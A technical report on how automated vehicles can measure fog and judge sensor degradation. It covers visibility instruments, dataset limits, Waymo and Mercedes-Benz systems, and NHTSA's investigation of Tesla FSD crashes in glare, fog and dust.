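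A detector that misses only distant parked cars would do much better on this score than one that misses the lorry ahead. But the score depends on which multipliers are chosen, and it is still a number between 0 and 1 rather than a hazard rate. Calculating a hazard rate also requires knowing how often a vehicle meets such an obstacle in such weather, and how often it detects the obstacle too late to brake.

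Panwar and colleagues tested software that removes fog from images before detection. They found that two standard measures of image quality poorly predicted whether the defogged images improved detection.

### How little dense fog there is

The roughly 1,000 frames of dense fog from the 2019 drives are a small sample. The car recorded ten frames a second and the team labelled every hundredth, so the dense-fog frames represent about three hours of driving if the sampling was even. Bijelic and colleagues added 1,500 labelled frames from a fog chamber, with visibilities of 30, 40 and 50 m. They also cite an estimate that thick fog occurs during only 0.01% of typical driving in North America, which makes such data hard to collect.

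K-Radar's six fog sequences contain 3,578 frames, or about six minutes, and because visibility was not measured, we can't tell how much of that time the fog was dense. *Fog-FWL* has 7,527 frames of machine-made fog, but they show only one to three vehicles in a parking lot, 10 to 20 m from a lidar. In the 1,069 hardest frames, the echo from the target was among the three strongest for only 34.9% of the laser rays that should have hit it. Ordinary lidars report only the two or three strongest echoes, so most of the vehicle would be missing from their data. The dataset has no radar data, so it can't be used to test whether radar would detect what the lidar misses.

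Such small samples can reveal a serious weakness but cannot establish a low failure rate. If a system detected the nearest obstacle in all 1,000 dense-fog frames, and the frames were independent, its true miss rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. By comparison, the example from Werling's team in an earlier section allowed one failure in two million encounters. Frames from the same drive are also far from independent. If each of K-Radar's six fog sequences counted as one trial and a system passed them all, its true failure rate per sequence could be as high as 39% at the same confidence level.

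The labels are another source of bias. Paek and colleagues drew their boxes mainly from the lidar data, and used the radar and a dashboard camera where the lidar had lost an object. A car that none of these sensors detected would have no label, so missing it would not lower the score. Such cars are most likely in the worst weather, so the scores for those conditions may be too high.

### What track tests of production cars can show

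Average precision (AP) measures only detection. A track test with a dummy vehicle or pedestrian in fog, rain or darkness also shows whether the car brakes and stops in time, and the tester can measure the speed of any impact. For a buyer choosing between two cars, this is better evidence than a benchmark score.

A comparison of production cars is much weaker evidence about sensors, because the cars also differ in their software, brakes and tyres, and in the detection confidence required before braking. If a camera-only car stops and a car with lidar does not, the lidar may have registered the target while the software discarded it. The opposite result would be just as ambiguous. The K-Radar results show how large the effect of software can be, since two networks with the same types of sensor differed by 30 points in heavy snow.

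A fair comparison would use one car, to keep the brakes and tyres the same, and two versions of the software, each trained for the sensors it uses. Both versions would be tested on the same track and in fog of the same measured visibility. Just covering the radar could give a misleading result, because software that was never trained without radar may fail for that reason, as the camera tests above suggest.

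The test also needs many runs, because a car that fails one run in ten will usually pass a single run. Showing with 95% confidence that a car fails in fewer than 5% of runs takes 59 runs without a failure. Some runs should have an empty lane or a harmless object, such as an overhead sign, because a car that brakes for everything would pass every run that has an obstacle.

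## Instruments that measure fog, visibility and road wetness

Nobody measured visibility when K-Radar's test car drove through fog, although airports and weather services have instruments for this. The second remedy is to install such an instrument on the vehicle or beside the road. Its usefulness depends on how accurate the reading is and whether it applies to the air between the vehicle and the next obstacle.

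### How light becomes a visibility figure

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather and climate, describes several instrument designs in *Measurement of Visibility*. All of them estimate how strongly the air weakens light and convert the result into meteorological optical range (MOR).

A transmissometer sends a beam of light to a receiver at a known distance, called the baseline, and measures the fraction T that arrives. For a baseline of a metres,

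MOR = a · ln(0.05) / ln(T)

If 40% of the light crosses a 75 m baseline, the MOR is about 245 m. This method follows the definition of MOR closely, so technicians use transmissometers to check other instruments. Each transmissometer works over a limited range, because a small error in T becomes a large error in MOR when nearly all or almost none of the light arrives. If T is off by one percentage point, a 75 m instrument measures MOR to within about 5% between roughly 94 and 800 m.

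Cars are too short for this method. Along a 2 m beam on the roof, fog with an MOR of 100 m would remove only 6% of the light. An error of one percentage point in T would change the calculated MOR by about 18%. On a clear day, a film of dirt that blocked 6% of the light would give the same reading as fog with an MOR of 100 m.

A forward-scatter meter shines light into a small volume of air and measures how much of it droplets deflect towards a receiver set at 20° to 50° to the beam. Technicians calibrate the meter with a plate that scatters as much light as a known fog. If the plate matches fog with a meteorological optical range (MOR) of 50 m and the air scatters half as much light as the plate, the MOR is 100 m. The instrument takes up only 1 to 2 m.

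In a comparison that WMO published in 1990, the best forward-scatter meters had a standard deviation of about 10% at visibilities from roughly 100 m to 50 km. Forward-scatter meters as a group were less accurate than transmissometers in low visibility. Vaisala, which makes both, also rates transmissometers as more accurate there. A vehicle at 25 m/s (90 km/h) needs about 99 m to stop under the stopping formula and dry-road assumptions used earlier, so the 10% figure applies only down to about the visibility at which this speed becomes dangerous.

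A backscatter meter has its lamp and receiver in one housing and measures the light that comes straight back. It is compact, but WMO considers the relationship between that light and visibility unsatisfactory. A visibility lidar avoids the problem by measuring how quickly the echo fades with distance. In uniform fog with an MOR of 100 m, the echo from 60 m is 9% as strong as the echo from 20 m, after correcting for the weakening with distance that occurs even in clear air. Patchy fog requires a more complicated calculation.

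| Instrument | Air sampled | Range of MOR | Stated accuracy | Use on a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmissometer | A beam from a few metres to 150 m long, sometimes 300 m | About 1 to 25 times the baseline | About 5% in the middle of the range | Poor, because the baseline is too short |
| Forward-scatter meter | A small volume beside the instrument | About 100 m to 50 km for the best | About 10% for the best | Possible |
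| Backscatter meter | A small volume in front of the housing | No general figure | Unsatisfactory | Compact but unreliable |
| Visibility lidar | A path ahead of the instrument | Up to nearly 2,000 m | Poor near 2,000 m | Possible, and it measures ahead |

### A fog meter on a car roof

The US Federal Highway Administration's *Environmental Sensor Systems for Safe Traffic Operations* (1995) describes a year of tests near Duluth, Minnesota. Researchers compared four roadside sensors with video images of target signs at known distances. They first corrected each sensor's readings to fit the images as closely as possible. One sensor's readings had to be multiplied by 0.51, which suggests that they had been about twice as high as they should have been. After correction, three of the four sensors were within 20% of the observed visibility in fog, on average. Errors were larger in snow, and on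 one snowy day two of those three differed from the observed visibility by 61% and 176%.

The researchers also mounted a forward-scatter meter half a metre above a car's roof. The meter, designed for US Air Force aircraft, was 46 cm long and weighed 1.8 kg. It took a reading about every two seconds, whereas many of the roadside sensors took one a minute. Vibration, tunnels and oncoming headlights did not interfere with its readings.

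The meter's readings fell below 500 m in 16 periods, and video confirmed low visibility in every one. The Federal Highway Administration mentions no period that the meter missed. That is encouraging, but with only 16 periods, the true miss rate could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). In the earlier example, which used invented miss rates, a fog instrument had to detect more than about 95% of the fog to outperform an added radar.

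Its accuracy was less encouraging. The researchers parked the car beside the target signs and made three comparisons:

| Visibility from the signs | Average meter reading |
|---|---|
| 67–80 m | 102 m |
| 100–150 m | 133 m |
| 80–100 m | 213 m |

Two of the three readings were too high, one by a factor of more than two. The manufacturer suggested that wind had carried the fog across the sensor's body, thinning it before it reached the measuring point. This error always makes visibility look better than it is, so a vehicle that relied on the reading would drive too fast. Three comparisons with a parked car are very little evidence, and the test did not check the meter's accuracy at driving speed, when airflow around the car could reduce the error or make it worse.

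### Fog behind the car and fog ahead

Visibility in a small volume of air fluctuates quickly, so instruments usually average many readings. The WMO found that averaging for more than a minute doesn't improve the readings of most instruments, though the noisiest need two minutes. A minute is short for a weather station, but a car at 25 m/s travels 1.5 km in that time.

Suppose the car drives from air with an MOR of 1,000 m into fog with an MOR of 50 m, and its software reacts when the one-minute average falls below 200 m. If the software averages the MOR values, the car travels about 1,260 m into the fog before the software reacts. If it averages the extinction coefficient σ and then converts the result to MOR, the distance is about 320 m. Averaging σ is much safer because a few readings in dense fog raise the average sharply, but 320 m is still more than three times the stopping distance.

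Even an instant fog reading can come too late to prevent a crash. If a lorry is standing 60 m inside the fog and the car brakes fully as soon as it enters, the car will still hit the lorry at about 71 km/h under the same assumptions. To avoid this, the car needs data about the fog before reaching it.

According to WMO, a visibility reading is accurate only if the sampled air resembles the surrounding air within one meteorological optical range (MOR). Patchy fog does not meet this condition. WMO adds that such cases are infrequent and that instruments often register a change before an unaided observer does. These reassurances suit a fixed station but may not hold for a car, which can cross a patch of fog within seconds.

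Accuracy tests also tend to leave out patchy fog. In *Verification of the Vaisala LT31 Transmissometer*, a study for the Dutch weather service, Strickland and Bloemink (2025) compared instruments over a year, but only in stable fog. This makes sense for calibration, because two instruments a few metres apart may be in different fog. The resulting accuracy figures therefore describe how well an instrument measures the air inside it, but provide little information about conditions on the road 100 m ahead.

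### What visibility does not reveal

Even when the MOR is correct, the range of a driving sensor can differ from it. In the earlier example, fog with an MOR of 50 m cut the lidar's range to 31 m but left the radar's at 193 m. Using 50 m as the range of every sensor would overestimate the lidar's range and greatly underestimate the radar's. WMO also warns that the formula linking light loss to MOR holds for fog droplets but needs more care in rain, snow or blowing sand.

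A driving sensor's range in fog also depends on its own condition. At an MOR of 100 m, the same lidar reached about 48 m. If dust on its window had already cut its clear-air range from 200 m to 50 m, it would reach only about 24 m in that fog, but the fog meter's reading would be the same. The meter would also not detect low sun that blinds a camera, since glare does not make the air less transparent.

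Low sun can disturb the meter. The WMO recommends mounting fixed instruments so that the sun never enters the receiver's field of view, usually by pointing the receiver away from the equator. A car changes direction, so its meter would need screens and pulsed light, which the receiver can separate from sunlight.

Dirt affects the two main designs differently. On a transmissometer, it blocks part of the beam and makes the fog look thicker. Vaisala's *Transmissometer LT31* describes this as fail-safe, because a disturbed instrument underreports visibility. On a forward-scatter meter, which is much less sensitive to dirt, a thin film weakens the scattered light and can make the fog look thinner. Modern versions of both measure the dirt on their windows and issue a warning, and some correct for it.

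Snow and ice blocked one of the Duluth roadside sensors five times, and it reported zero visibility and a hardware fault. A vehicle that used only the visibility figure would stop for no reason, so it needs the fault signal as well. Spider silk and swarming insects also scatter light and cause false fog readings. Software can remove the resulting spikes, but WMO warns that removing spikes caused by real droplets would overstate visibility.

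### Wet roads and Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot

The safety margin depends on stopping distance as well as visibility. A wetness sensor can show that the vehicle needs more distance to stop, but not how far the vehicle can see.

Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz, uses such a sensor. The system drives in heavy traffic on approved German motorways, initially at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz (2022) lists a road-wetness sensor in the wheel arch alongside the lidar, rear-window camera and microphones, which are among the extra equipment it considers indispensable for safe Level 3 driving. The company does not say there how wet the road must be before the system will not start or prompts the driver to take over. The sensor's presence therefore shows that the company wanted this measurement, but not how much it contributes to safety.

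A wetness reading could also change how a vehicle drives. HELLA, which makes a road-wetness sensor for vehicles, says its signal can adjust the following distance and the point at which the anti-lock brakes engage. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues suggest detecting heavy rain and then assuming weaker braking in the stopping-distance formula. At 60 km/h, the formula gives a stopping distance of about 52 m if the vehicle can brake at 5 m/s² and about 61 m if a wet road reduces that to 4 m/s², so a vehicle that recognised the wet road would start braking about 9 m earlier.

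The wheel-arch sensor has the same weakness as the fog meter, because it measures the road that the car has already reached. A sensor that relies on tyre spray would also give little warning of ice, which produces none. Sensors set into the road surface can measure more, but only at one spot. Lufft's *Intelligent Passive Road Sensor IRS31Pro-UMB* lists measurements of water film up to 4 mm deep, surface temperature, friction and the share of ice, as well as the ability to distinguish between dry, damp, wet, and icy or snowy roads.

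The roof-mounted meter in Duluth measured the type and intensity of precipitation as well as visibility. Zhang and colleagues report that the operators of Mcity, a driverless shuttle at the University of Michigan, used a much simpler indicator: they stopped the service whenever rain or snow required the windscreen wipers to run continuously.

There has been little opportunity to see what Drive Pilot's wetness sensor achieves. In the United States, Mercedes offered the system only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted it to highways in daylight. In January 2026, *Mercedes-Benz pauses US L3 Drive Pilot to focus on new tech* (McDee, 2026) reported that the company would stop offering it on its newest models, starting with the 2026 S-Class. WardsAuto attributes the decision to the difficulty of state-by-state certification and doubts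 about the system's value to customers. Mercedes is now promoting MB.Drive Assist Pro, which also works on city streets. It is a Level 2 system (DeMattia, *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*), so the driver must supervise it.

### How Waymo measures fog

Waymo's *A fog blog* (2021) describes horn-shaped "mobile weather stations" on some of its cars in San Francisco, which collected data on the density of fog droplets. Waymo has used such instruments mainly to train its ordinary driving sensors to detect fog and other local weather, so that the car could adjust its behaviour in thick fog.

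A year later, Waymo's *What's in the forecast* (2022) explained that the company had combined camera, lidar and radar data with reference measurements from visibility sensors. Each car can therefore calculate a numerical estimate of meteorological visibility as it drives. An ordinary car needs no fog meter, but its estimate comes from the same sensors that fog degrades. Waymo does not publish the estimate's accuracy, so outsiders cannot compare it with a good forward-scatter meter, which is accurate to within 10%.

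Waymo also combines its cars' estimates into a map that shows fog moving in from the Pacific and clearing later in the morning, and uses the map to decide how to run its service at a given time and place. This partly addresses the problem of fog ahead, because a car can benefit from a measurement that another car made farther along the road. The benefit depends on how recently another car passed, which matters most on quiet roads and in fast-changing fog.

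### Weather stations beside the road

Waymo built its own map partly because public weather stations are often in the wrong place. Many are at airports, and conditions at San Francisco's airport can differ greatly from those in the city's Sunset district. Another station is on a mountain at 3,553 feet, above most of the region's clouds, so it cannot detect the fog below.

Official visibility figures can also be slow to change. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN 15-111* (2019), a manual for weather observers, describes averaging ten minutes of data from a single point. If fog reached the sensor three minutes ago, seven of those ten minutes of data still come from clear air. An automated vehicle would need the latest readings as well as the official average.

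Roadside stations can warn a vehicle before it reaches fog, but only if the fog covers a station. With stations 5 km apart, a randomly located patch of fog 200 m long would cover one only 4% of the time. The Federal Highway Administration concluded that continuous coverage would take many sensors, and that their cost would at first limit them to known fog spots and busy roads. This is reasonable where fog keeps forming in the same valley, but it offers little protection elsewhere.

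Companies already sell such data to carmakers. Xweather advertises road-weather information from beyond the range of a vehicle's sensors as a "virtual sensor with an infinite range", but this information is useful only where the measurement or forecast is accurate for the particular stretch of road. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety in Cold Climates* combines data from roadside stations and vehicles, and examines whether a car's air-temperature sensor can indicate road-surface temperature. Its narrower aim is to help automated vehicles avoid leaving their operational design domain (ODD) unnecessarily in winter. That would make them available more often, which is a different benefit from preventing crashes.

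### From fog warnings to fewer crashes

Fog warnings work by persuading human drivers to slow down, and drivers could slow down much more than they do. Near Duluth, traffic averaged about 112 km/h in good visibility and 100 km/h when visibility was 54 m or less, although a vehicle needs about 117 m to stop from 100 km/h under the earlier stopping formula. The Federal Highway Administration measured these speeds without testing a warning system, so they show how large the problem is but not how much a warning would help. It also cites earlier research in which motorists responded well to snow and ice warnings, but that research examined their behaviour rather than crashes.

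Comparing crashes before and after a fog-warning system is installed can easily mislead, though it seems a more direct test. Serious fog pile-ups are rare, and a road authority may install a system because one has just happened. Suppose a stretch of road averages one pile-up every ten years. Even if the warnings had no effect, there would be a 61% chance of no pile-up in the five years after installation. A fair comparison needs many sites, similar roads without warnings, and a record of how much fog each had.

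Even a well-established benefit of fog warning signs for human drivers would not carry over directly to automated vehicles, because it depends on both the sensor's accuracy and drivers' willingness to obey the sign. An automated vehicle can obey every warning, which might make the benefit larger. It might also already drive more slowly in fog than people do, which would leave less for a warning to improve. Measurements of how often and how early a station detects fog do carry over.

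None of the work described here measures the effect on the safety of automated vehicles. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues propose a fog instrument but do not test one. The Duluth researchers measured accuracy, and Waymo reports better weather data without saying how many collisions or late detections it prevented. To measure the effect, researchers could drive the same vehicle with and without the instrument's reading and count how often it detects an obstacle too late to stop. Some runs would need fog that begins between the vehicle and the obstacle, because an instrument on the vehicle is weakest in that situation.

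## Judging visibility from the driving sensors themselves

In degradation detection, software analyses data from a vehicle's cameras, lidar and radar to estimate visibility and judge whether those sensors can still see well enough. This requires no fog meter or other extra hardware, and it covers the road ahead as well as the air around the car. It can also, in principle, detect glare and dirt, which a fog meter cannot. However, fog or glare can corrupt the data the software uses to make this judgement.

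### Signs of fog in the data

Fog fades distant objects more than near ones, so a camera can estimate its density by comparing similar objects at two distances. Suppose two lane markings, at distances d₁ and d₂, would have equal contrast with the road in clear air, and the camera measures contrasts C₁ and C₂. The fog formula used earlier then gives

σ = ln(C₁ / C₂) / (d₂ − d₁)

If a marking 50 m away has 41% of the contrast of one 20 m away, σ is about 0.03 per metre, which means an MOR of 100 m.

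The estimate is accurate only if the near and far markings are alike. If the far marking is freshly painted and has 25% more contrast than the near one, the same fog appears to have an MOR of 133 m, and the vehicle may drive too fast. If the far marking is worn and has 20% less contrast, the formula gives an MOR of about 400 m even on a clear day.

Glare and dirt cause a different error. An even film of dirt that halves the contrast of both markings leaves the ratio of the two contrasts unchanged, so the formula still estimates visibility through the air correctly but can't be used to detect the camera's loss of contrast. To detect the film, the software also needs to know how much contrast the markings should have.

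Lidar data contain other signs of poor visibility. In the Ingolstadt test hall, Sezgin and colleagues found that the nearest echo usually came from the ground in dry air but from droplets very close to the sensor in rain and fog. The number of ground points also fell, as described earlier. Neither sign is specific to fog, since a puddle or a van ahead also removes ground points. Echo strength is even more misleading. Its average over the scene was highest in fog because the droplets around the sensor returned strong echoes. Software that treated strong echoes as a sign of good data would therefore have rated the lidar highest in fog, the weather that degraded it most.

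The software can also look for disagreement between sensors. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor for a car with a camera and a lidar. The monitor calculates a region of interest around the car from its speed, steering angle, size, acceleration and deceleration. Within that region, it compares the two sensors' object lists, which give each object's class, size, distance, time and detection confidence. If the lists differ by more than a set threshold, the monitor marks the perception output as invalid, and another component triggers a fallback. The researchers tested this on a model car in a laboratory and judged the results qualitatively, so they reported no error rate.

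Such a monitor cannot detect an error that both sensors share. In the invented fog example from an earlier section, the camera missed 50% of objects and the lidar missed 40%, independently. If a lorry is standing in the lane, exactly one sensor detects it 50% of the time, and the monitor raises an alarm. Both detect it 30% of the time. In the remaining 20%, both miss it, and the monitor raises no alarm because both outputs show an empty lane. Adding the example's radar, which misses 5% of objects, would reduce these undetected failures to 1%, so adding a different type of sensor improves monitoring as well as detection.

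### The monitor from Ingolstadt

Sezgin and colleagues used their recordings from the hall to build a monitor for each sensor. Each monitor is meant to show whether weather is affecting its sensor, how strongly, and in which part of the sensor's view. This is more useful than identifying the type of weather, because the same fog can blind one sensor and barely affect another.

The researchers first extracted features that change with the weather from each frame of data. They then labelled the sensor's performance in that frame as good, moderate or poor, using an indoor positioning system, which a car on the road lacks, to record the test SUV's exact position.

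| Sensor | Features the monitor uses | Measure behind the label |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Contrast, sharpness and brightness | The detector's confidence in the SUV, and the overlap of its box with the true one |
| Lidar | Density and strength of the points, changes in the nearest and farthest distances | How widely the points on the SUV were spread |
| Radar | Spread of speeds, density of the points, raw signal strength, size of clusters | Number of points from the SUV |

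The next step was to find rules that predict the label from the features. Sezgin and colleagues chose fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories, so an image can count as both somewhat blurred and somewhat sharp. Each small set of rules takes two inputs and gives one output, and the sets are linked in a tree whose final output is the sensor's rating. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, built and tuned the rules. The researchers wanted a method whose reasoning engineers can inspect, even though a neural network might have been more accurate.

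Distance matters for lidar and radar, so those two sensors have a separate tree for every 2 m of range. On the road, the monitor would extract the same features from each new frame and run them through the trees, without needing any vehicle's position. For radar, it also maps the distances and speeds at which raindrops produce echoes, so that downstream software can treat detections there with caution.

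Sezgin and colleagues tried the monitor on new recordings and present individual frames as examples. In fog, it correctly rated the lidar as good at close range and worse farther out. It rated a foggy daytime camera frame as good and a foggy nighttime one as moderate. In the daytime frame, the detector had drawn an accurate box around the SUV, so the rating was right by the researchers' own measure. But the SUV was never more than 20 m away, and a car needs 40 m to stop from 50 km/h. If the fog was as dense as in their main tests, where visibility was about 8 m, an object 40 m away would have kept less than a millionth of its contrast. A "good" rating for a whole image therefore does not show that the car can continue at 50 km/h. The camera would need ratings by distance, like those for lidar and radar.

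The examples show that the method can work, but not how often the monitor misses real degradation or reports degradation that is not there. A safety case needs both rates. The setting was also easy, with sensors on a fixed stand, one white car and one background. On a real drive, brightness and contrast change as the car passes bridges and hedges. Park and colleagues tested their camera reliability estimate on recordings from real roads, but they measured its effect on detection scores, not how often the estimate was wrong.

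### When a degraded image looks normal

When a camera image shows no lorry, the road may be empty or fog may be hiding a lorry. The detector's confidence values do not help distinguish these cases, because the detector assigns them only to objects it finds.

A blinded camera is often easier to detect than moderate fog. A lens covered in mud gives a dark image that hardly changes as the car moves, and direct sun saturates a patch of pixels. In moderate fog, the nearby road, its markings and the car in the next lane still look sharp, and only the lorry at 80 m is missing. Low contrast is not a reliable sign of fog, because a snow-covered field under a grey sky may have even less contrast in clear air.

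Making the monitor more sensitive also produces more false warnings. Suppose visibility is too poor for the cameras during 1% of driving time, and a monitor gives a warning during 95% of that time but also during 1% of the time when visibility is good. False warnings would then make up about half of its total warning time. Drivers who see warnings on clear days may learn to ignore them, and a driverless car would slow down or stop unnecessarily.

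A second sensor type and a separate instrument have different blind spots from software that checks the camera's own image:

| Can it detect the problem? | Software checking the camera image | Comparison with radar | Fog meter on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog around the car | Often, if suitable reference objects are in view | Only if the radar detects something the camera misses | Yes |
| Fog that begins farther ahead | Sometimes | As above | No |
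| Low sun | Often, from saturated pixels | As above | No |
| Dirt on the lens | Often, if it is heavy | As above | No |
| Can the car still detect the obstacle? | No better than before | Perhaps, by radar | No better than before |

The fog meter's main advantage over the software is that it does not rely on the camera, so its reading changes even in moderate fog that leaves the image looking normal. The software's main advantage is that it responds to anything that alters the image. The two would tend to fail for different reasons and so complement each other, but only the radar offers a way to detect the lorry once the camera has lost it.

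### Nine Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

The largest public test of degradation detection is an investigation by the US regulator NHTSA into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance system for customers. FSD uses only cameras to steer, accelerate and brake, and the driver must supervise it. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it also developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The software was supposed to detect when visibility became too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

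On 28 November 2023, a Tesla Model Y using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, places the crash on a highway between Flagstaff and Phoenix, Arizona. The victim, a 71-year-old woman, had got out of a car in sun glare to help direct traffic after an earlier collision. Tesla and her family settled a lawsuit in 2026 on undisclosed terms.

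Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. In October 2024, NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covering about 2.4 million cars. The evaluation listed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including the fatal one.

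In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA asked Tesla how many visibility alerts each car had given, how long before the crash the last one came, and how fast the car was going at impact. NHTSA defined reduced visibility as a condition the car cannot clear itself. Ordinary rain and darkness may therefore not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes involving Tesla's FSD, one of which caused an injury and another a death. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, concludes that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, with missing or late warnings. In each of these, FSD had lost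 track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A warning just before impact is of little use. Suppose a driver supervising a car at 100 km/h takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². To stop in time for a stationary obstacle, the driver needs the warning almost five seconds before the car would reach it. With three seconds' warning, the car would still hit the obstacle at about 80 km/h.

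Tesla analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that the updated detection system "may have affected" three of them if it had been installed. By Tesla's own estimate, the update would have made no difference in the other six. In those three, the effect could range from a slightly earlier alert to an avoided crash. Nine crashes are also too few for a reliable percentage. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of crashes the update could affect would be about 7% to 70%.

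The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

### From evaluation to engineering analysis

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and widened it to about 3.2 million cars. In the document opening the analysis, NHTSA raised concerns about the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated". It did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

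The alleged defect had changed since 2024, when NHTSA was examining whether FSD failed to detect or respond appropriately to poor visibility. The engineering analysis concerns a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. It therefore focuses more on the monitor than on the choice of cameras, and Tesla could in principle resolve it with better warnings and no radar.

The agency did return to radar in a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The fourth of its 24 requests concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to changes in the detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on vision alone. The agency asks for related internal messages, technical reports and test records, and for an explanation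 of how the document relates to any design changes.

The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that it almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar catches situations cameras miss, but acknowledges that its contents are unknown. The document's title fits that guess, but it would also fit a collection of older cases in which radar had prevented a crash, or a proposal that Tesla's engineers later rejected. Electrek also reports private messages in which Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He added that no such radar existed then, and that the car would be less safe with ordinary radar than with cameras alone.

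Other requests in the letter may be more informative than the one about radar. NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how soon the system recognises that its view has become obscured, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. For two versions of the detection software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", it asks for the numbers of correct warnings, false warnings and missed cases, and for how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust. The counts of warnings and missed cases would give the error rates missing from the published research on monitors.

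The letter also covers the trade-off between missed and false warnings. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA asks what studies supported this. It also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. NHTSA then lists public statements about FSD, including a Tesla post that it "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. A driver who believes the post has less reason to watch the road closely when visibility disappears, so the loss of the chime matters more.

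### Tesla's photon-counting update

Tesla's approach to glare is to change how its software uses the cameras. According to NHTSA, the company said in an April 2025 earnings call that it had made a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the degradation glare causes in its cameras. The name suggests that the software uses the amount of light each pixel records, before the usual processing turns those values into a picture.

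The idea behind this is sound. An ordinary digital picture has 256 brightness levels, while raw data with 12 bits per pixel have 4,096. At an MOR of 50 m, an object 100 m away keeps 0.25% of its contrast. Even if the object would span the full brightness range in clear air, the remaining contrast is less than one level in the ordinary picture but about ten in the raw data. Software might be able to use a difference that the picture has lost. But random noise can hide such a small difference, and a pixel that the sun has driven to its maximum contains no further detail. "Eliminates" is therefore a strong word even for glare, and the claim as NHTSA describes it does not cover fog or dust.

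Tesla has test data on this but has not made them public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers a presentation to NHTSA on 22 July 2025 that included data from low-visibility situations, and argues that releasing the presentation would help competitors. In the July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks for a technical description, the test results, and a list of the cars and software versions that have the capability. It also asks Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether photon counting would have improved detection. The estimate of three crashes out of nine is for the update to the degradation detection system, not for photon counting.

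Tesla's replies throughout the case have been at least partly confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) covers marked parts of its first response, on the grounds that they revealed how FSD works in reduced visibility. A later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

Tesla's answers to the July 2026 letter were due on 12 August. A week earlier, Tesla asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those to 23 September. Those eight include the requests for information about "Radar Saves Us", the crash-by-crash data, and the test records on photon counting. The engineering analysis was still open at that point, and if Tesla again claims confidentiality, the most important answers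 may not become public.

### What nine crashes can show

The case is good evidence that a degradation detector on production cars can fail in ordinary conditions such as glare, fog and dust, and at the same moment as the perception it is supposed to check. In the additional crashes from Tesla's responses, FSD lost or never detected the vehicle ahead, and the warning was late or missing. One would expect detection and warning to fail together when both depend on the same cameras.

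The crashes NHTSA selected do not show how often the detector fails, because a warning that works usually leaves no crash to investigate. Nine failures in 100 encounters with dense fog or blinding sun would be alarming, but nine in ten million would be much less so. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly mileage driven with FSD, which would help, but the mileage in poor visibility would be more useful.

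To know how many of the crashes radar would have prevented, someone would have to establish for each one whether the radar would have registered the obstacle, whether the software would have acted on the echo, and whether the car would have braked in time. The answer probably differs from crash to crash. Radar easily detects a moving vehicle ahead in dust, but a pedestrian standing near stopped cars is among the hardest targets, for the reasons given earlier. It is therefore unclear whether radar would have prevented the fatal crash, even though glare does not affect radar.

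An overall figure would require a comparison group of similar cars with radar, which this investigation lacks, as did the one into unexpected braking. This investigation covers cars from as early as the 2016 model year, and Tesla fitted radar until 2021, but NHTSA describes FSD as relying exclusively on cameras, even in cars built with radar. Comparing older cars with newer ones would therefore not isolate the effect of radar.

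With so few crashes, even a perfect comparison group would leave much uncertainty. Suppose a matched fleet with radar had driven the same distance and had three such crashes instead of nine. If radar made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

Tesla may have better evidence than the crash count. In the July letter, NHTSA asks for any validation work on reduced visibility from before or after the 2021 change, and for comparisons of how different versions and configurations performed. If Tesla ran the same foggy or sunlit scenes through its software with and without radar, the results could show how many obstacles each version detected in time to brake.

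## Slowing, stopping or handing over once conditions are known

A correct fog warning, whether from a fog meter or from software that checks the driving sensors, prevents a collision only if the vehicle acts on it in time. The vehicle must take a reading, compare it with a limit, choose a response and complete it before its perception range falls below its stopping distance. Otherwise, it will be driving too fast to stop within the distance it can see.

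### Speed limits from perception range

Solved for speed, the stopping-distance formula used earlier gives the highest speed v from which a vehicle can stop within a perception range d:

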